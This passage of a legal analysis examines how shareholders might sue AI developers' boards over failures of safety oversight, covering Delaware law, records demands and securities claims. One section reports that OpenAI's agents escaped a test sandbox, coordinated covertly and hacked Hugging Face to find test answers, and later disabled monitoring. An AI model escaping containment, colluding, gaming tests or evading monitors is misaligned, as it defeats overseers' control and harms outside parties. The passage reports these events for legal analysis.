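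This gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI has two safety documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. In May 2026 it published the shorter *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated that as its framework under SB 53. According to Not For Private Gain, the shorter document applies largely to models deployed externally and omits a commitment to stop development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both accounts can be true, in which case a breach of the older document may violate only company policy, which would help a shareholder much less than a violation of the law would.

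SB 53 limits how far a developer can narrow its promises. As the Stanford post explains, a framework must address the danger that models get around internal oversight, and developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own use of models. A framework that ignored internal models could therefore violate the statute. But the post advises shareholders to treat a violation of SB 53 as one fact among several, because missing a report does not prove that any director acted in bad faith.

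The EU's law has more severe penalties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale, as The Next Web reported in August. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed asks developers to make a board committee or an independent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, which is close to what Delaware judges look for. But the law exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and much of the worst AI behaviour of 2026 occurred in such tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Those investigations may settle what the exemption covers.

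### What voluntary promises and audits add

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force, because American judges in negligence cases ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common. Their example is a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for sailing without a working radio, although most tugs then did the same. On this reasoning, a developer that ignored a respected risk standard could owe compensation to the people it harmed. Its directors could still escape an oversight claim, because that claim requires bad faith, not just negligence.

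In September 2026, AI companies made another set of voluntary promises in an accord with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, but a company would not break any law by missing either deadline.

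The audits could nonetheless produce the evidence that shareholders usually lack. An auditor's report is dated, written and specific, and the auditor's career does not depend on the company's managers. A report telling directors that agents can escape from a test environment is close to an ideal red flag if they do nothing about it. Directors who order repairs and check on them can use the same report as their best evidence. This assumes that the auditors report to directors and not only to the managers whose work they examine.

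### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on its products, to measure the models' full ability, and it tried to seal the models off from the internet. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

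OpenAI's own account supplies most of the dates, and Not For Private Gain adds the alert of June 27.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software store | Nobody |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet from an environment without permitted access | An internal team, which also saw an agent using the message board |
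| June 27 | Suspicious agent activity continues | Responders, who traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4–8 | Agents crash the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents reach the internet again | The security team, whose leaders did not know how important the message board was |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| July 19–20 | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | The security team, which then connected them to Hugging Face |
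| July 21 | OpenAI announces its models' role | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which was receiving briefings |

Investors learned of the break-in in July but did not learn most of its history until later. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility five days later. Unnamed people then told Reuters that earlier tests had produced odd behaviour, including disconnected monitoring systems, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. Reuters could not link those incidents to the attack, and OpenAI said that the story contained inaccuracies. OpenAI did not publish its full technical report, which included the warnings from May and June, until August 26. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI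 hack*, quote its concession that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

The outside investigation did not examine those early signals. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the week from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. Their 91-page report explains in detail how the agents cooperated. A shareholder would learn more from a record of who received the June 27 alert and whether anyone passed it on.

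#### What a shareholder would still have to prove

A company's staff can know of a danger without its board knowing. Staff saw warnings in May and June, but no public evidence shows that a director heard of them before the attack. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the earlier failures. California's suit over the incident accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it names OpenAI's two main entities as defendants, not their directors.

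A shareholder could build a claim on either of two hypotheses. The first is that someone told the committee in late May or June that agents were getting out, and its members let the tests go on without asking how managers would respond. To support this, the shareholder would need a dated report or minute that describes the escape itself. A general statement that models were becoming harder to control would probably be too vague, as some of the Boeing reports were.

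OpenAI's structure complicates this version because the committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. In September, according to Not For Private Gain, everyone on the Foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the Group's board. The other committee members' knowledge would therefore count against them as directors of the Group. But the shareholder must show that at least half of the Group's board could not judge the matter impartially, and two or three informed committee members might not be enough.

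The other hypothesis is that the board never set up a way for news of this kind to reach it. The committee might have overseen releases while reports of escapes during internal tests went no higher than a security team. In support of this, OpenAI never meant to release the research model, its monitors of models' written reasoning were not running during these evaluations, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. But OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the committee oversight of model development as well as deployment, and its *Preparedness Framework* covers internal models. Since the law requires only a good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system, a claim based on this hypothesis would probably fail unless the committee's records showed that it had never discussed internal testing.

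The shareholder would also struggle to name the law that OpenAI broke. New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU's exemption for research may cover the tests. SB 53 applied, but most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The agents' hidden cooperation might qualify. OpenAI could answer that it was testing for hacking, and the shareholder could reply that the test covered attacks on a practice target, not on OpenAI. No court has interpreted the provision.

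Federal law generally punishes breaking into computers only when it is intentional, and no human at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Even if a court found a violation, the shareholder would have to show that directors knew about it.

#### The board's best defence

The directors would first point to the committee, which existed before the incident, had the power to stop a release, and had used that power. Not For Private Gain recounts Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. A shareholder would have trouble calling the committee a sham.

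The directors would argue that employees misjudged the warnings. Responders examined the June activity and wrongly decided that the test could continue, and the engineers who patched the system in July believed they had fixed it. Bad decisions by staff do not make the directors disloyal. There was also no statute on how to seal a test environment, which makes the case similar to SolarWinds.

OpenAI's response to the July attack also helps its directors. The company said on July 21 that it was regularly briefing the committee on stricter controls and accepting that they would slow its research. It hired outside security experts, restricted the research model and slowed the model's training. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, to the committee. Delaware judges give considerable weight to such responses, but a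 court examining the attack would care most about what directors knew before it.

On the public facts, the board would probably win an early dismissal. Dismissal would be harder to win for any later harm, because since July no director can plausibly claim not to have known of the danger. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control during testing. If agents cause serious harm again, a shareholder could cite both as warnings and ask what the directors did about them. The shareholder would also cite the reported decision to disband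 the Preparedness team, which assessed dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere. But if the directors had pressed managers for repairs and followed up on them, the 2026 Boeing ruling would still favour the directors.

### Rosen v. Pichai

On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit in federal court in California against 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), Rosen alleges that Google trained its models on pirated collections of books, images and music, and took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that Illinois law requires. He calls this a business strategy of asking forgiveness instead of approval.

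No one in the case claims that a model was dangerous. Yet Rosen's theory fits the oversight test better than a claim over the Hugging Face break-in would, because it rests on statutes that Alphabet allegedly broke for profit. Rosen also cites warnings that directors could hardly have missed: copyright suits against Google from 2023 and 2024, a $100 million settlement over face data, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Eslinger (2026) reports that Rosen accuses the board of ignoring red flags while a "tidal wave of litigation" built up.

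| | Hugging Face break-in | Rosen v. Pichai |
|---|---|---|
| Who has sued | California; no known shareholder suit against the directors | A shareholder, on Alphabet's behalf |
| Law at issue | Uncertain | Copyright and an Illinois law on voiceprints and other biometric data |
| Warnings | Staff saw them; nothing public shows that directors did | Public lawsuits against the company |
| Weakest point | What the board knew | Whether directors knew the conduct was illegal |

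Rosen's case is far from certain to succeed. A lawsuit is only an accusation, and a board that hires good lawyers to fight it has not ignored it. The copyright rules are also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Directors who relied on legal advice about such questions would be in a similar position to Illumina's directors, who won. The Illinois law is clearer, so the voiceprint claim may be the stronger half of the case. Rosen's claims remain allegations. He has personal knowledge only of his own acts, bases the rest on his lawyers' investigation, and expects more evidence once he can demand documents.

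A ruling in Rosen's favour would be the first sign of how judges view oversight of an AI business, but it would give little guidance on safety. He also asks the court to find that the directors broke federal rules on what companies tell shareholders before a vote, so the case could go forward on that claim alone.

### What scholars and lawyers expect

Most commentators expect judges to apply the existing test rather than invent one for AI. The Akerman lawyers call the earlier case law a blueprint. According to a 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog about boards that use AI to monitor their own companies, courts will examine procedure, not technology. Directors need not understand how a model works inside, but they do need to keep checking whether their reliance on experts and managers is reasonable. A board that delegates the whole subject and never returns to it may lose the legal protection for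 relying on experts.

Commentators are less sure whom AI's opacity will help. Bongiorno and colleagues warn that systems nobody can fully explain are hard to monitor and hard to diagnose after an incident. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), which also concerns boards that use AI for oversight, predicts that directors will find it harder to demonstrate good faith. It also predicts that the same systems will generate fuller records for judges to read, which could favour either side. The Hugging Face incident did produce detailed records. The agents left thousands of messages and pages of written reasoning that let OpenAI reconstruct the attack almost hour by hour, but none of that material shows what a director knew.

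The first successful case may come from outside the leading developers. The Stanford post suggests that a mid-sized logistics company whose AI rewrites its own scheduling code overnight could be a cleaner test than a famous laboratory. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Tian, 2026) raises the possibility of an oversight suit against the chip maker's directors if they never questioned its chief executive. Such a suit would not need a new theory of AI risk, since its outcome would depend on whether the minutes recorded any questions.

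## Getting the board's records and the right to sue

A shareholder who wants to see a board's minutes has to ask for them before suing. In most lawsuits, the plaintiff can force the other side to hand over documents after filing a complaint, but the complaint in an oversight case must already contain specific facts. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect certain company records through a books-and-records demand, without suing the directors. Mondaq (2026) reports, in its coverage of the second Boeing ruling, that shareholders still build their oversight claims on records they get this way.

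### Asking for the records

The shareholder makes the demand in a letter, written under oath, that proves they own shares, states their purpose and describes the records they want. The purpose must be reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing by directors qualifies if the shareholder has some evidence that makes wrongdoing a credible possibility. In a report on *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Mitchell (2026), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, describes this standard as the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the court to order the inspection.

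Shareholders can use news reports to support a demand for company records. In March 2026 a divided Delaware Supreme Court ruled for a Paramount shareholder whose demand followed press reports about the company's controlling shareholder. According to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026), the court accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerges after the demand. This helps investors in AI developers, because much of what outsiders hear about internal incidents comes from unnamed employees who talk to reporters. An OpenAI shareholder would have stronger evidence, since the company conceded that it could have responded earlier to the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

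### What shareholders can see since 2025

Section 220 once covered mainly formal documents such as minutes. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) recounts how judges over time gave shareholders access to emails and texts as well, some of them many years old. The Delaware General Assembly reversed this in March 2025 with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), known as SB 21. The act defines "books and records" as nine kinds of document, and a judge cannot ordinarily order a company to produce anything else. The new limits apply to demands made after February 17, 2025.

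Most of the nine are routine, such as the charter, the bylaws and three years of annual accounts. Three could show what directors knew or whom they depend on: board and committee minutes from any date, the materials directors received in connection with actions they took, and the questionnaires in which directors disclose ties that might compromise their independence.

| Record at an AI developer | Available by default? | What it could show |
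|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the board's safety committee | Yes | Whether directors discussed internal testing at all |
| Papers the board read before approving a model's release | Yes | Which risks the directors accepted |
| Incident report that directors read but did not act on | Open to dispute | That they ignored a red flag |
| Directors' independence questionnaires | Yes | Financial or personal ties to a founder |
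| Release decision that executives made without the board | No | That the decision never reached the directors |
| Safety staff's alerts, emails and chat messages | No | What employees knew, and when |

The disputed row matters most for an oversight claim. The statute covers materials provided "in connection with actions taken by the board", so a company could argue that it does not cover a report the directors did nothing about. The shareholder could answer that receiving the report and asking for an update was an action. Even if the company won that argument, the minutes should show that the report was on the agenda.

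OpenAI's structure creates a separate obstacle. Section 220 lets shareholders see the records of subsidiaries their company controls, but gives them no similar right to the records of its parent. An investor in OpenAI Group could therefore ask for the Group board's minutes, but would have no default right to those of the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Group's parent, the OpenAI Foundation.

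A PBC must also give its shareholders a statement at least every two years, without their having to ask. The statement must include the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and facts about how well the company has met the objectives. If the company's stated benefit is safe AI, a vague statement would not prove bad faith, but it could help a shareholder decide which records to request.

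### When a judge can order more

SB 21 leaves two exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, a judge can order it to produce the functional equivalent, such as an email summarising what the directors decided. A judge can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential to the purpose of the request.

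The first ruling on the amended statute came in December 2025, when Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, awarded nearly every record requested by the former chief executive of an events platform, who was also its largest outside shareholder. But the company had failed to defend the case, so the magistrate took the shareholder's allegations as true. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* reports that, on the magistrate's reading, a compelling need exists when the records are pivotal and the nine standard kinds do not supply the information, and clear and convincing evidence must be "free from serious doubt".

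Dayforce, a payroll software company, did defend itself. It had agreed to be bought by the investment firm Thoma Bravo for $12.3 billion, and told shareholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before signing. The day after the announcement, its chief executive posted that "This will continue to be fun!!" Shareholders asked for informal messages that might show when he learned that he would stay. Mitchell found good reason to investigate but refused to order the messages' release, because the shareholders had not shown that these were the only meaningful source. Dayforce had already handed over 54 documents, including minutes and presentations. The ruling came just over ten months after the first shareholder's demand.

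Shareholders must therefore prove that documents they have never seen are essential. The best way to do this is to find a gap in the formal records. For example, if a safety committee's minutes note that members "discussed the June incident, details circulated separately", a request for those details would stand a much better chance than a request for every message about escaped agents.

### Whether the limits hide failures of oversight

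The argument for SB 21 is that shareholders were using their right to inspect company records to start litigating before they sued. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) criticizes some shareholders for seeking documents that ordinarily become available only after a lawsuit is under way. Searching years of executives' messages is expensive, and the company pays for much of it even if the suspicion turns out to be groundless. An oversight claim also depends on what directors knew, which their own papers are likely to show better than engineers' chat logs.

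Lawyers for shareholders see the amendment as a serious loss. Prickett Jones, the firm that represented the winning shareholder in the Paramount case, wrote that the amendment substantially narrowed what investors can obtain. Directors learn things by telephone and text as well as from slides, and a company that expects to be sued can keep important warnings out of the board's files.

The limits probably do less harm to oversight claims than to suits over mergers, where private conversations often decide the case. If the minutes never mention safety, the shareholder can use that absence as evidence, as the shareholder in the Blue Bell case did. The main danger is a committee that meets regularly but records only that it "reviewed safety matters" and discusses the substance by message. Because minutes would exist, the exception for missing minutes would not clearly apply. The shareholder would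 then have to meet the much harder test for specific records, and a judge might dismiss the case without learning what the directors had read.

The company can also require the shareholder to treat all the records the company produced as part of any later complaint. If the shareholder quotes one damaging line from a document, the company's lawyers can then show the judge the rest. This is fair to directors who did respond to a warning, and it helps explain how a large number of reports could defeat the claim against Boeing's board.

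SB 21 has survived its main constitutional challenge, *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided on February 27, 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that the court upheld the provisions that protect transactions involving conflicted directors and controlling shareholders, and those that set when the law applies. Wright pointed out that the challengers had not attacked the limits on inspecting records, which are in a different part of the law.

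### Showing that the board could not decide fairly

A shareholder with good records must still explain why the company's own board should not decide whether to sue. Delaware excuses a shareholder from asking the board first only if asking would be futile. The test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), in which a union pension fund wanted the directors of Facebook, now Meta, to repay what the company had spent on an abandoned plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. For each director, the judge asks whether that person:

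- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it;
- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

The shareholder can sue if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the directors. The Facebook fund lost because it could not show this for enough of them.

An oversight claim usually depends on the second question. At Anthropic the shareholder would need to satisfy it for four of the seven directors, such as the two members of the safety and risk committee, the chief executive and the president. If minutes showed that all four had read a specific warning and knowingly left it unanswered, the shareholder could probably go ahead with the suit. If the warning had reached only the committee, the shareholder would be two directors short.

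The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose most of Anthropic's directors would not by itself disqualify them. Delaware courts have long held that directors can be independent of whoever put them on the board. SB 21 contains a similar rule, though only for conflicted transactions. The trustees would not normally be defendants in an oversight claim, so a director's loyalty to them would give little reason to doubt the director's judgment about suing fellow board members. The trust may therefore make a derivative suit harder to bring, because its appointees are more likely than friends of the founders to count as impartial.

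Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta does not by itself make its directors dependent on him. A shareholder would have to show that a director has ties to him, such as a job, a valuable business relationship or an unusually close friendship, and that Zuckerberg himself faces liability or benefited. An executive whose livelihood depends on him is the easiest to disqualify.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has no futility exception. Under the state's *Business Organizations Code*, the shareholder must send the company a written demand and wait 90 days before suing, unless the company rejects the demand sooner or the delay would cause it irreparable injury. If independent directors conclude in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that the suit is not in the company's interest, the court must dismiss it. A shareholder opposing dismissal can generally get evidence only about the directors'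 independence and inquiry, not about the alleged wrong.

### Owning shares at the right time

Delaware and Texas both require a shareholder bringing a derivative suit to have owned shares when the wrong happened, or to have received them by operation of law, for example by inheritance, from someone who owned them then. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, so an investor who first bought shares that day cannot bring a derivative suit over a warning the directors ignored in October. An employee or early backer who already held shares in October could.

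A failure of oversight is harder to date than a vote to approve a merger. If a board ignores a danger for two years, someone who buys shares halfway through can point to what the directors did afterwards, but a court may decide that the wrong was complete before the purchase. A shareholder who already owned stock when the main warning reached the board avoids that dispute.

Delaware judges generally apply a three-year limit to claims for breach of fiduciary duty, starting when the directors commit the wrong, even if the public learns of it later. If a committee ignored a warning on June 1, 2026, the claim would ordinarily expire around June 1, 2029. Courts can pause the period while the wrong is concealed, but only until a reasonably alert shareholder would have had reason to investigate. The period may keep running during a dispute over records, so it is risky to rely on a pause. In Texas,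 the usual limit is four years, and a written demand pauses it for the waiting period and another 31 days.

### How much stock is enough

An ordinary Delaware derivative suit has no minimum holding, as Open Casebook notes, so the owner of one Alphabet share can bring an oversight claim. To sue over a PBC's balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million of stock if that is less, according to the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Texas lets listed companies require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of the shares, and lets shareholders combine their holdings.

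| | Company worth $1.4 trillion | Company worth $1.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, ordinary oversight claim | One share | One share |
| Delaware PBC, listed, balancing claim | $2 million | $2 million |
| Delaware PBC, unlisted, balancing claim (2%) | $28 billion | $38 billion |
| Texas, highest threshold allowed (3%) | $42 billion | $57 billion |

The $2 million option is the lower threshold for any listed PBC worth more than $100 million. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, so $2 million was about 17,900 shares, which a pension fund or a wealthy individual could easily hold. An unlisted PBC, as OpenAI Group was when it took its present form in 2025, has no dollar option, so very few of its investors could bring a balancing claim.

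Shareholders who meet the PBC threshold can still lose on the merits. On July 29, 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of MPower Financing, a student lender organised as a PBC, who had approved a rescue financing that raised two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The shareholders conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest and challenged only their search for a better price. Greco and Guarnera explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that the statute protected the directors because their decision was informed and disinterested. An oversight claim avoids that protection if it alleges that the directors never made a decision.

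SpaceX's bylaws adopt the full 3%. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* calculates that a shareholder would need about $53 billion of stock to qualify at the $1.77 trillion valuation of SpaceX's public offering. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares in that offering, so the buyers of roughly 70% of them would have to act together. Deminor, which earns money by funding investors' claims, quotes public pension officials who thought that only Elon Musk was likely to qualify. A group that qualified would still have to allege fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The bylaws also restrict where shareholders can sue and send some disputes to arbitration.

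### The first rulings on the Texas threshold

Vladimir Gusinsky owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). He objected to the airline's decision to end free checked bags and demanded that the board act. About three weeks later, Southwest began requiring shareholders to own at least 3% of its shares to sue on the company's behalf. Texas had enacted the law allowing such minimums two days earlier. Gusinsky then sued, and on March 17, 2026 a federal judge in Texas permanently dismissed the case.

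Sidley's *Texas Corporate Litigation Reforms Take Hold* (2026) explains that the court applied the threshold because Gusinsky had not sued before the law took effect, and a demand letter did not count as a suit. The judge thought Southwest was "just as likely" to have been responding to the new law as to his letter. The judge also found that the law did not unconstitutionally take away a right he already had, because the claim belonged to the company.

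Gusinsky also argued that the directors had adopted the threshold to protect themselves. The judge ruled that this, too, was a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, which only a derivative suit could raise. So a shareholder below the threshold cannot challenge it on that ground, even if its timing is suspicious. The ruling does not bind Texas state courts, and Gusinsky abandoned his arguments that the law conflicts with federal law and with the Texas constitution's guarantee of open courts. Another plaintiff could still raise both.

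A month later, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in a case that involved an AI developer more directly, *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Shareholders alleged that Musk had moved Tesla's staff and microchips to his AI company xAI and that Tesla's directors had failed to oversee him. They filed three suits in Delaware in May and June 2024, the last on June 13, hours before shareholders approved Tesla's move to Texas and a bylaw requiring such suits to be filed there. The judge enforced the bylaw and dismissed all three suits, noting that Tesla had announced the bylaw before anyone sued. The judge did not decide whether demand was futile.

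The shareholders could try again in Texas, but Tesla (2025) adopted a 3% threshold in May 2025, after they had sued. Unless Tesla waives it or a Texas court treats the new case as a continuation of the old one, the reasoning in *Gusinsky* would probably bar them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) expected an appeal. Other shareholders face a similar risk, because collecting records before suing gives a company time to change its rules.

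### Whether large thresholds are fair

Gusinsky's case shows why companies want a minimum stake. He owned about 0.00002% of Southwest and asked a court to review its baggage policy, while other shareholders would have borne most of the airline's costs. Supporters also argue that investors consent to the rule when they buy. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) defends disclosing a restriction and letting buyers decide, but concedes that almost nobody can afford 3% of a company worth trillions.

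Consent is weaker for pension funds that track a stock index, since they may have to hold SpaceX whatever its bylaws contain. A percentage threshold also becomes harder to meet as a company grows. A 3% stake in a $500 million company is worth $15 million, which a serious investor might own. At SpaceX's size, 3% excludes major institutions as well as people who hold 100 shares. Delaware's $2 million threshold requires a real stake and still leaves thousands of investors able to sue. At a company worth over a trillion dollars, a 3% rule can block a well-documented oversight claim as easily as a frivolous one.

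### How claims fail at this stage

Apart from holding too little stock or missing a deadline, shareholders commonly lose the right to sue in these ways:

- **They sue without the records.** The complaint then rests on news reports, which seldom reveal what directors knew.
- **They sue too soon after asking for records.** In one case under the amended statute, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the shareholder's main lawsuit had made the purpose of his records demand moot.
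- **They ask a Delaware board to sue.** Asking concedes that the board can judge the matter fairly, and the shareholder can then challenge only the way it refused.
- **They disqualify too few directors.** Proof against three of seven is not enough, however strong it is.
- **They lose their shares.** A merger that turns the shares into cash usually ends the right to sue, even if the shareholder opposed it.

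A shareholder can also lose because another shareholder sued too soon. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a dismissal in Arkansas blocked a Delaware suit over alleged bribery at Walmart. The Delaware shareholders had spent years obtaining records, while those in Arkansas had sued without them and failed to show demand futility. Alphabet's shareholders face a similar risk. If the federal court in California decides that Phil Rosen should have asked the board to act, that ruling could stop another shareholder with better evidence from arguing that demand was futile.

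## Suing over what investors were told about safety

An investor who overpaid for shares because a company misdescribed its safety work can avoid most of the obstacles to a derivative suit. The claim belongs to the buyer, who does not have to show that the board was biased, own 3% of the company, or have held shares when directors ignored a warning. Buyers usually sue through a securities class action, in which one or a few investors act for everyone who bought during a given period. Someone who lost $2,000 could rarely afford to sue alone, so a class waiver, a term that requires each shareholder to sue separately, would stop most of these suits.

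The judge in such a case compares what the company told investors with what was true at the time, and does not decide how well directors supervised safety. Directors who oversaw safety badly but described their failings accurately would not be liable to these investors.

### Errors in the offering document

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, finances and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses if that document, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact. They can also recover if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.

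Buyers do not have to prove that anyone lied, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Every director is also liable, as are the executives who signed the document and the underwriters, the banks that sold the shares. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving due diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate.

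Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter than Delaware's oversight duty, and a Delaware exculpation clause does not block a federal claim. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held an outside director liable even though he had joined the board only weeks before the offering, because he had relied on the managers' assurances without checking them. No court has decided what a reasonable investigation of AI safety involves, but a director who approved a description of containment tests without asking the people who ran them would have a poor defence.

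Section 11 damages depend on the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. Suppose a scandal cut the price to $60 before investors sued. Someone who paid $83 could claim $23 a share, and so could someone who paid $111.50 on the market, because Section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. While the shares trade above $83, buyers who still hold them have no Section 11 damages to claim.

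Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so people who bought on the market may be unable to show that their shares came from the offering. The six technology companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a separate private placement probably could not sue under Section 11.

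### Fraud in any public statement

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers more than offering documents. Investors can base a claim on an interview, a blog post or a published safety report, but they have more to prove than under the laws specific to offering documents.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement made in connection with buying or selling shares |
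| Who can be liable | The company, its directors, signing executives, underwriters and some experts | The company and the people who made the statement |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; directors can prove diligence | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness |
| Reliance | Usually no proof needed | Required, though courts often presume it |
| Cause of the loss | Defendants can prove that something else caused it | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it |
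| Time limit | One year from discovery, at most three from the offering | Two years from discovery, at most five from the violation |

Courts presume that investors relied on a company's public statements when its shares trade in an efficient market, on the theory that the price reflects those statements and every buyer relies on the price. That helps shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and probably Anthropic. Until OpenAI's shares trade publicly, each of its investors would have to show that they personally relied on a statement. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an offering and expected to list by early 2027.

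In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that hid a model's escape would therefore break the rule if it had praised its containment, but not if it had never mentioned how it contains its models.

### The pleading rules of 1995

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 because it thought investors were filing too many weak suits. Under the act, a Rule 10b-5 complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and give specific facts that raise a "strong inference" of fraudulent intent. The Supreme Court decided in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

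The innocent explanation will often be strong in a safety case. If engineers reported an escape and executives believed it was fixed, a later assurance that testing was secure could be wrong without being fraudulent. The act also generally bars investors from demanding documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so they must rely on leaks, official reports and former staff. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a Connecticut suit that survived with the help of former employees' allegations that a company's health-data platform had never existed. The strong-inference rule does not apply to Section 11 claims, which require no proof of intent.

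The act also gives companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it for its registration statement, although judges have long applied a similar doctrine. Courts also dismiss claims over vague optimism, or puffery. The National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) reports that a California court dismissed a suit over AI abilities on both grounds.

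A company runs a greater legal risk by falsely telling investors it has reached a named safety level than by telling them "We take safety seriously." Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes a suit over self-driving vehicles in which the judge allowed claims about technical terms to proceed but dismissed claims about plain-English phrases with essentially the same meaning.

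### How Anthropic's warnings protect it

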